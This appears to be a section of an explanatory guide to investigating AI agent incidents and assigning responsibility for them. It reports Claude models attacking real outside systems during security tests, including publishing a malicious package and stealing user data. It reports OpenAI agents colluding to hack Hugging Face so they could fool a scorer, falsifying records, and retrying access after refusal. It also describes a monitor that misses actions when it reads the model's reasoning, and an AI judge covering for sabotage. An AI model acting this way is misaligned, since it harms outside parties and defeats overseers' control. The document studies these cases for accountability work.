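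All four of Anthropic's tests were security exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, which was false. The table lists the main events.

| Model | What else went wrong | Harm outside the test | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model needed something from outside the test to carry out its plan | It published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
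| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically | It broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | It downloaded users' data and altered records | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally disabled its target, and the command for giving up did not work | It took control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its token budget |

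A good timeline also records what the agent had been told at each point, what it could see, and who could have stopped it. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and settled on its plan by the 70th, but did not publish the package until about the 1,400th. A person or a monitor therefore had more than 1,300 actions to intervene. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The way an incident ended can be misleading. The internal research model stopped on its own, but when Anthropic restarted it from that moment many times, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic concludes that the original outcome may have been lucky.

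Timelines also need corrections. Anthropic first wrote that PyPI had removed the package after about 90 minutes, then changed this to less than an hour. An investigator who publishes early should expect to make such changes and keep them visible.

### Testing competing explanations

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing and that they had acted recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

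Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But this misconfiguration only made the intrusions possible, and a model that detected the open connection could have stopped.

The false statement that the model had no internet access made this harder, because a model that then reached a real website had to doubt either the statement or the website. Mythos 5 and the internal research model mostly concluded that they were using a simulated internet. None of the prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to attack, so the instructions did not resolve the question either.

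However, the evidence against a simulation was strong. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The false statement alone also cannot explain the Opus 4.7 incident, because that model recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway.

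To separate these causes, Anthropic changed what the models had seen and restarted them from chosen points in the transcripts. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and moment | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Added signs that the internet was real | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
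| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before, 40% if it came three turns earlier, and never without one |
| Internal research model, after losing its target | Gave it a permitted way to abandon the task | It abandoned the task every time, within four turns |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Added evidence that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
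| Opus 4.7, at the same point | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23% of replays, mostly by only reading data |

Similar intrusions therefore had different causes. Permission mattered most for Opus 4.7, so clearer instructions might well have prevented the attack. The internal research model mainly lacked a way to give up. Stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. It reliably abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays.

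The replays have weaknesses. They begin partway through an incident, so a model may continue misbehaving simply because the transcript already contains misbehaviour. In the longer replays, another Claude model invented the tool results, and language models classified most of the outcomes. None of the replays Anthropic describes reruns an incident from the start with a truthful prompt, so nobody knows how many of the intrusions the false statement caused.

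The office can use the same method on a smaller scale to find out whether the filter's block led the agent to write the account number in words. The integrator could run the task with a test address, 50 times with the filter on and 50 times with it off. If the agent writes the number in words 40 times with the filter on and once with it off, the block almost certainly caused the difference. The office would then know to change what happens after a block, whatever the agent's "motive" was.

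Some causes of an incident date from the model's training, earlier than an office can investigate. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. It chose the version trained without those tasks because employees found it more usable and its test results were only slightly worse. The company now considers this a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse, though it found no single root cause. In a later comparison, a version trained with more such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic had chosen.

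### Questioning the model afterwards

An investigator can ask an agent why it did something. Anthropic did this by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point, adding a question from a person and generating the model's answer. The model bases its answer on the transcript up to that point and, unlike a witness, has no separate memory of the event to consult.

The answers depended heavily on how and when Anthropic asked. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. Telling the model that its answer was a private note that its operators would not read raised the figure from 13% to 27%. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity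 in only 7%.

Leading questions can also produce confessions. 75% of the time, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to access the company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the permission did not. That concession is correct, but it doesn't show that the model knew this during the attack. The follow-up question may have made it consider permission for the first time.

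Questioning a model can still show whether it can recognise a problem when someone points it out. If it can, a reminder or an approval step at the right moment may help. If its answers contradict each other, at least one is not an honest report of what the model believes, but no set of answers can establish what it believed at the time of the incident.

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with tools that translate it into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations. It says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But the replays seem more informative about what caused an action, because they compare what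 the model does under different conditions and do not depend on its account of itself.

### Six days with the Hugging Face records

The July attack on Hugging Face began during a test of whether OpenAI's agents could exploit known software weaknesses. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

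Wijk and colleagues concluded that many agents were already confident their tasks were impossible and seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had said that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. The difference matters for prevention because locking away the solutions would not have removed the motive to learn how to fool the scorer.

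OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards during training and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

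The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days, and they revised their report substantially each time. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That is a poor way to find agents that stayed out of the attack. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, chosen because the agents had used the message board.

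Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the three investigators could not have read them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

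These AI readers also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Wijk calls the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Anthropic saw a similar effect when it tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. An investigator who uses AI readers should probably have some of them judge the actions without seeing the reasoning.

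GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected it. It would have been safer to have another company's model read at least a sample of the transcripts.

The findings about who communicated are fairly secure. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages and estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain, because it relies on excerpts that AI readers selected and summarised. They also could not run the research model behind the other 95% of the agents, so unlike Anthropic, they had no way to test explanations with replays.

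### Reporting what nobody could check

Wijk and colleagues devote a large part of their report to these limits, which lets readers judge each conclusion separately. The office can do the same in a short table. The example assumes the office has filled the gaps in its log and run the replays described above.

| Finding | Evidence | What the office could not check |
|---|---|---|
| The email disclosed an account number | The recipient's copy matches the hash in the log | Whether the recipient forwarded it |
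| The agent put the number into words after the filter blocked a draft | The filter's log, and 100 replays | Whether the agent would have done the same with every kind of private detail |
| Four other emails contain numbers in words | A search of all emails since January | Emails the office deleted before January |
| The number came from the customer's record | The database log, and the connector's log of the outside service's reply | Whether the supplier also holds the number |

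The director can use the right-hand column to see where more work might change the conclusions. The column also prevents the common mistake of reading "we found four" as "there were four".

### Late discovery and late notice

Affected people can protect themselves only after someone tells them what happened. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the agents' first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion and contacted the FBI.

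Another OpenAI agent, given the task of summarising public data on medical spending, gained unauthorised access to the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site refused it access by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that the agent's trying again after being refused should have raised an alarm.

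OpenAI began disclosing this and similar incidents on 23 September. It told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity and started reviewing 50 petabytes of data, at a reported cost of over $500,000 a day. Warnings that depend on a search of old records come late, and by then an affected organisation may have deleted its logs of what the agent did.

The Indian Express does not report when OpenAI discovered the Medicare access, when it informed the Australian government, or whether the agent was working for a customer. Without those two dates, readers cannot tell how much of the delay came from failing to notice the problem and how much from waiting to disclose it. These failures need different fixes, so companies should state in every notice when the event happened, when they discovered it, and when they first told those affected.

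### METR's proposal for independent investigations

On 28 July, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish what happened, under what conditions, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address them.

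Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was one of these narrower ones, and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have gone further.

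The case for regular investigations also rests on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the agents exceeded their assigned tasks, deceived their operators or did both. Some escaped test environments or gained extra permissions, and others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents involved more than one company's agents, but they can't establish how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident or how many incidents went unrecorded.

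METR's own inquiry into Anthropic's four intrusions should come closer to its proposal. The agreement gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described the inquiry as under way in early October. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was a separate study of AI research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

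As of 23 November, METR's list of updates contained no report on the intrusions. One may still exist, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report, which METR did publish. Without a report from METR, the explanation of Anthropic's incidents rests mainly on Anthropic's own work, although the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.

### Which incidents someone has to report

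The office may have to report the leaked email under a law that isn't specific to AI. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. The office must record every breach, including those it need not report.

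Laws written for AI generally require reports only for serious harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

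California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents falsified some of their records during a test that was not designed to make them do so. The developer is the first to judge whether this showed a materially higher risk.

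US Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that reporting incidents like the Hugging Face attack was still voluntary, and he wants to make it mandatory. At a Senate hearing in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, called for companies and the government to publish more about unwanted agent behaviour and how well safeguards work (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

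Any mandatory reporting rule has to define which misbehaviour counts. A rule that required actual harm would exclude an intrusion that failed by luck, while one that covered every violation could overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it because the website or application was simulated. None of these episodes touched a real person's account, but the pattern was relevant to what the model later did on the real internet.

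A reasonable compromise would require prompt individual reports whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to a real outside system or discloses someone's private data, even if no one can prove harm. Developers could report milder behaviour in tests and training as regular totals, with examples. Anthropic says it is establishing a process for publishing such findings, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. A company that sets its own criteria can also change them, so outsiders would need to see the criteria as well as the reports.

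The office can set a stricter rule for itself than the law does. It could tell an affected customer within a day of confirming a leak, even if the cause is still unknown. It could also record a near miss whenever the filter blocks a draft. It should also inform the integrator, because other offices may be running the same agent and filter.

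## Working out who is responsible for a harm

The investigation found that the agent had spelled out a customer's account number in words after the filter blocked its first draft. Suppose it also found that the filter recognised only digits, and that an employee approved the email without reading it closely. Nobody disputes these facts, but the developer, the integrator and the office can each still blame the other two.

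Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. The table separates four questions that people often run together.

| Question | What would settle it | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | What would have happened if each party had acted differently | The rewording, the gap in the filter and the approval all contributed |
| Who could have prevented it? | Each party's power, knowledge and time | The integrator could have tested the filter with numbers in words; the employee had about a minute for each draft |
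| Who had a duty to prevent it? | Laws, contracts and written rules | The office under privacy law, and the integrator under its contract |
| Who must pay for it or repair it? | Laws and contracts, sometimes regardless of fault | Probably the office first, which may then recover some of the cost from the integrator |

Each question about responsibility needs its own answer. For example, a manager who learns that an employee approved a harmful email might dismiss them, although the approval shows only that the employee was one of the causes of the harm.

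### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that no one can fairly be held responsible for certain harms. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to influence it. A machine that learns can acquire behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so neither has enough control to be fairly blamed for it. Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, and concluded that society would have to face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

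An agent's behaviour can be unpredictable and still be within people's control. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would spell out this number in this email. But anyone who builds a filter can foresee that private data will sometimes appear in an unexpected form, and can test for it or require a careful human check. Being unable to predict a particular act is an excuse only if the kind of harm was also unforeseeable.

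Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding someone responsible includes several practices besides blaming, such as asking for reasons and demanding better conduct, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology. His argument is persuasive when applied to the office, which can explain itself to the customer and repair the damage even if nobody deserves blame, but it helps less when the customer wants to know whose fault the leak was.

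Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem instead. Their *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes

- a culpability gap, when nobody deserves blame for a harm
- a moral accountability gap, when the people involved cannot explain what happened to those affected
- a public accountability gap, when citizens cannot get such an explanation from public institutions
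- an active responsibility gap, when people do not know about their duties to prevent harm or cannot carry them out

Dividing the responsibility gap into parts is more useful to an auditor than treating it as a single gap, because each part has a different remedy. Better logs help explain what happened but do not make anyone culpable. The gap in active responsibility is the easiest to close in advance, since it includes duties that have not been assigned to anyone.

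### Many hands and convenient scapegoats

Dennis Thompson called the older worry, that too many people are involved, "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected the two simplest answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group. He would judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they had a real choice. He also did not think officials could excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same.

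Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Programming errors, poor safety engineering and inadequate responses to early reports all contributed. She also identified three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim the rights of ownership while disclaiming liability. All three could appear in the office's dispute. For example, the integrator might call the gap in its filter the sort of bug every product has, and the office might tell the customer that "the AI" made a mistake.

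Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One case in her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light led operators to believe a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was still open, and the operators took much of the blame.

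The employee who approves emails could easily become a crumple zone, because their name is on the approval and "human error" is a simple explanation that puts no blame on the integrator. An auditor should check how many drafts the employee had to approve that day and whether the screen showed that the filter had blocked an earlier version. If the screen didn't show this, the employee had the formal power to stop the leak but lacked the information to use that power well.

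Responsibility is harder to assign when the people who contributed to a harm work for different organisations. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), point out that a system's behaviour is now often produced by several companies connected by flows of data. Each company can see only part of this chain, a limit the paper calls the accountability horizon. For example, an office that uses an AI system may know its integrator and perhaps the developer, but not the firm that hosts the database of an outside service the system relies on. A large supplier can also write contract terms that push responsibility onto smaller customers who have little power to change the product. The contract then shows who accepted a duty, but that party may have been unable to fulfil it.

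### Two ways to score a cause

Causal contribution is the part of the problem that people can put into numbers. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed the best-known measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Ask how many other facts would have to change before the harm depended on a given party alone. If the smallest such number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

A party that did not cause the harm has a responsibility score of 0. For example, if a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one supporter could have changed the result by switching their vote, so each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

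The leak needed the rewording, the gap in the filter and the careless approval. Removing any one of them would have prevented it, so k = 0 and each scores 1. In a different leak, the email needed no approval, and the number appeared both in the agent's draft and in an old message that the template added below it. Either fault was enough to disclose the number, so one would have to be removed before the harm depended on the other. Here k = 1 and each scores 1/2.

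These scores are not shares of a fixed total. In the first leak they add up to 3, so a court could not use them directly to divide a bill. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a group effort, always add up to the whole. To calculate them, add the faults one at a time in every possible order, and credit the fault that completes the harm in each. For a fault i among n faults, the share is

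φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of faults other than i. The value v(S) is 1 if the faults in S are enough to cause the leak and 0 otherwise. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the faults in S come before i. The table adds a third leak, in which the email needed a careless approval and at least one of the other two faults.

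| Leak | Fault | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three faults needed | Rewording | 1 | 1/3 |
| | Gap in the filter | 1 | 1/3 |
| | Approval | 1 | 1/3 |
| Either fault enough | Number in the draft | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | Number in the old message | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Approval needed, plus either of the others | Approval | 1 | 2/3 |
| | Number in the draft | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| | Number in the old message | 1/2 | 1/6 |

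The three faults in the third leak can be ordered in six ways. The approval completes the leak in four of them, and each of the other two faults completes it in one.

Dividing blame this way would be unfair. If the draft had been the only other fault, the employee's share would have been 1/2. The integrator's mistake with the template raises it to 2/3, even though the employee's conduct is the same in both cases. Using Shapley shares to assign blame could therefore turn the employee into a moral crumple zone.

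Shapley shares also depend on how the auditor divides up the faults. The integrator neither designed the filter to catch numbers written in words nor tested it on them, and either step would have prevented the first leak. If the auditor counts these omissions as two faults instead of one, there are four necessary faults, and the integrator's total share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Degrees of responsibility don't depend on this division, but they give the customer a score of 1 too, because the leak could not have happened if the customer had not given the office their account number.

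Nobody would blame the customer, because giving a company an account number breaks no duty. But this means somebody has to decide what the duties were, and which actions count as faults, before calculating the scores, so the scores cannot be used to work out those duties.

Chockler and Halpern accept that causing a harm differs from deserving blame for it. They define a degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they believed before they acted. In a firing squad of ten, one marksman has a live bullet and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An integrator that never imagined numbers written in words would have a degree of blame of 0, which seems to reward ignorance. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case of a doctor unaware of a drug's documented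 side effects, and note that a lawyer could ask what the doctor should have known, which is another question about duty.

The scores are still useful for deciding what to repair. Correcting only a fault that scores 1 would have been enough to prevent the harm. If two faults each score 1/2, correcting only one would not have stopped the leak.

### Finding the agent and the step automatically

The calculations assume that someone already knows which faults occurred. When several agents work together, finding the faults may mean reading a very long log, so researchers are trying to automate the job. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems on test tasks. An algorithm assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and the other 58 came from a team that people designed. A program reads each log and must name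 the agent and the step that experts judged responsible for the failure. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The first methods found the right step in about 26% of the runs by algorithm-assembled teams and 9% of the others. Two newer methods do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn each log into a graph showing what each step took from earlier ones, then trace the failure back along the links. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to choose up to four suspect steps and judge whether correcting each would have made the run succeed. As a baseline, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and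 Streif, 2026) calculates how often a rule would find the right step by always choosing the same position in the log.

| Method | Right step, algorithm-assembled teams | Right agent, same runs | Right step, team designed by people | Right agent, same runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position every time | 16% | – | 12% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 reading the plain log | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
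| Bakish and colleagues, with Opus 5 | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 66.7% | 32.8% | 74.1% |

In October, Liao and colleagues claimed the best score for naming the right step on both sets, but their comparison leaves out the 55.2% reported in August. They lead on the second set by two runs out of 58. The best methods still name the wrong step almost half the time on one set and about two-thirds of the time on the other. But they often come close. Bakish and colleagues' method named a step within three of the right one in 84% of the runs by algorithm-assembled teams.

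Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, partly because there are only a few agents to choose from, but it can be misleading. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read whole logs from a human-designed team of agents and named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. If a judge model blames the right agent for the wrong reason, the company could repair the wrong thing.

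A method also has to distinguish the agent that introduced an error from the agents that passed it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two birthplaces of American presidents farthest apart. An agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. At selected handovers, the BLADE method checks how an agent used the information it received. On 1,228 failed runs from five sets of tests, it found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than asking the same model to read the whole log at once. Using only the dependencies between steps gave mixed results, so the improvement seems to come from checking how agents used the information.

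Naagarajan and Streif give a reason to be cautious about high scores in general. In some of their tests of customer service agents, always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those agents had given up, and the researchers' labelling convention placed the fault at the step where the agent stopped. In replays, only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a step after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. Many failures may therefore have no decisive step to find. Several published methods clearly beat such position rules, so the criticism does not apply to all of them.

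The evidence on how well mistakes can be traced in long runs by a single agent is mixed. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), attribution scores for single agents are close to the maximum on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. But Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that the best of six leading models identified the first mistake in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of runs in which an agent operated a computer. A small model that they trained for this task did better than the large ones. Human annotators agreed fairly well on the first mistake (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73), so the task is reasonably well defined. Who&When Pro uses errors that researchers planted, and these are probably easier to find than natural ones.

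Even a perfect method's answer would depend on the definition of the decisive step. Who&When defines it as the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. In the email case, correcting the agent's second draft would have prevented the leak, so the Who&When definition points to the agent. The leak became inevitable only when the employee approved the email, so the inevitability definition points to the employee. An auditor who used the inevitability definition without thinking about it would tend to blame the last person who could have stopped the harm.

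These tests also start from failed tasks, whereas the email agent completed its task but leaked the number while doing so. Rahman and colleagues found similar cases in which agents deleted data during runs that the tests scored as solved. For now, automated attribution can help an auditor decide where to look first, but the auditor should check each result against the records or a replay.

### Alignment and accountability are different things

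If the developer responds to the leak by training its model not to reword blocked text, the new model might behave better, but the customer would still not know who is responsible for the next leak. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a model will behave well, from accountability, which concerns what happens when it does not. He argues that only the institution around the model can provide accountability.

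The argument is that people trust human operators because operators know they could lose their jobs or professional standing if they misuse their authority, and this knowledge affects what they do beforehand. Engineers can retrain an AI model, restrict its tools or switch it off, but it has no career to lose. The consequences of its actions fall on the people and organisations around it rather than on the model itself. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

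His main example is a hypothetical agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or removing a check, which would hide a real scientific problem. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut would know that a colleague might discover it later. Predicting the damage better would not give the agent the same reason to hold back, because it could foresee the damage and still take the shortcut if its task rewards finishing.

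DeBardeleben considers the objection that the law already settles who is responsible, since nobody expects an autopilot or a medical device to be accountable and companies answer for both. He accepts much of this but replies that liability mostly arrives after the harm, so the organisation has to turn it into controls that work before an action is carried out. He recommends that the process proposing an action should never be its only reviewer. A second model may not be independent enough to review it. He cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

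Another objection is that future systems might care about their own survival or reputation, and so respond to penalties. DeBardeleben thinks this is possible but risky, because such a system would also have a reason to hide its mistakes or resist being switched off.

The distinction is sound, but the contrast with human operators is probably too sharp. Fear of consequences works best on deliberate choices. The employee who skimmed the draft was not weighing a leak against their career, and a harsher penalty would do little to improve the attention of someone with another 150 emails to approve. DeBardeleben gives no measurements of how much deterrence improves human operators' work, and he admits that the pressure is often weak. His claim about institutions also follows partly from his definition of accountability, which includes only consequences that can change the future of the actor who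 bears them.

Kun puts more weight on what happens afterwards. He argues that questioning and sanctioning someone is meant to steer future behaviour, so the process should end in changes to the AI system. Retraining the email agent's model would then be a result of accountability, provided a customer, court or regulator could force the company to do it. He notes that market pressure and law make other industries accept such scrutiny. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment, for example, submit to testing because nobody would buy a hotspot that works with only some devices. He thinks neither is yet strong enough to do the same for AI.

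### Who has to pay

Courts and legislators have mostly refused to treat an AI system as a separate party that can be held responsible. The clearest case involving a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him that he could book a flight and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page of the website gave the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to give him a refund.

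The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had not told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and nobody established why it gave the wrong answer. The case shows that a customer can win without this information, although the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts.

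California has turned a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present other defences, including evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. The law therefore rejects the simplest version of the responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible because the machine acted alone. Defendants can still raise Matthias's more careful point that people may be unable to foresee what a learning system will do.

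In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the person can claim full compensation from any one of them.

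Poor records can count against a company under the directive. A court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can restrict it. An integrator could hardly use this defence for the gap in the filter, because a single test with a number written in words would have revealed it.

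However, the directive would not help the customer whose number leaked. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the person did not use for professional purposes, but it does not cover an invasion of privacy alone. The customer would instead rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to compensation for damage from a breach of its rules. The office is probably the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the integrator may be a "processor", which handles the data on the office's behalf. If both are responsible for the damage, either may have to pay the customer in full and can then claim back the other's share.

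This arrangement is a sensible way to handle harms to which several parties contributed. The customer does not have to understand the supply chain, and the companies, which know far more about it, can argue among themselves about how to divide the cost. Shapley shares might be a useful starting point, but a court would also consider who broke which duty. A contract can change which company finally pays, but it does not remove the customer's claim.

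### California's case against OpenAI

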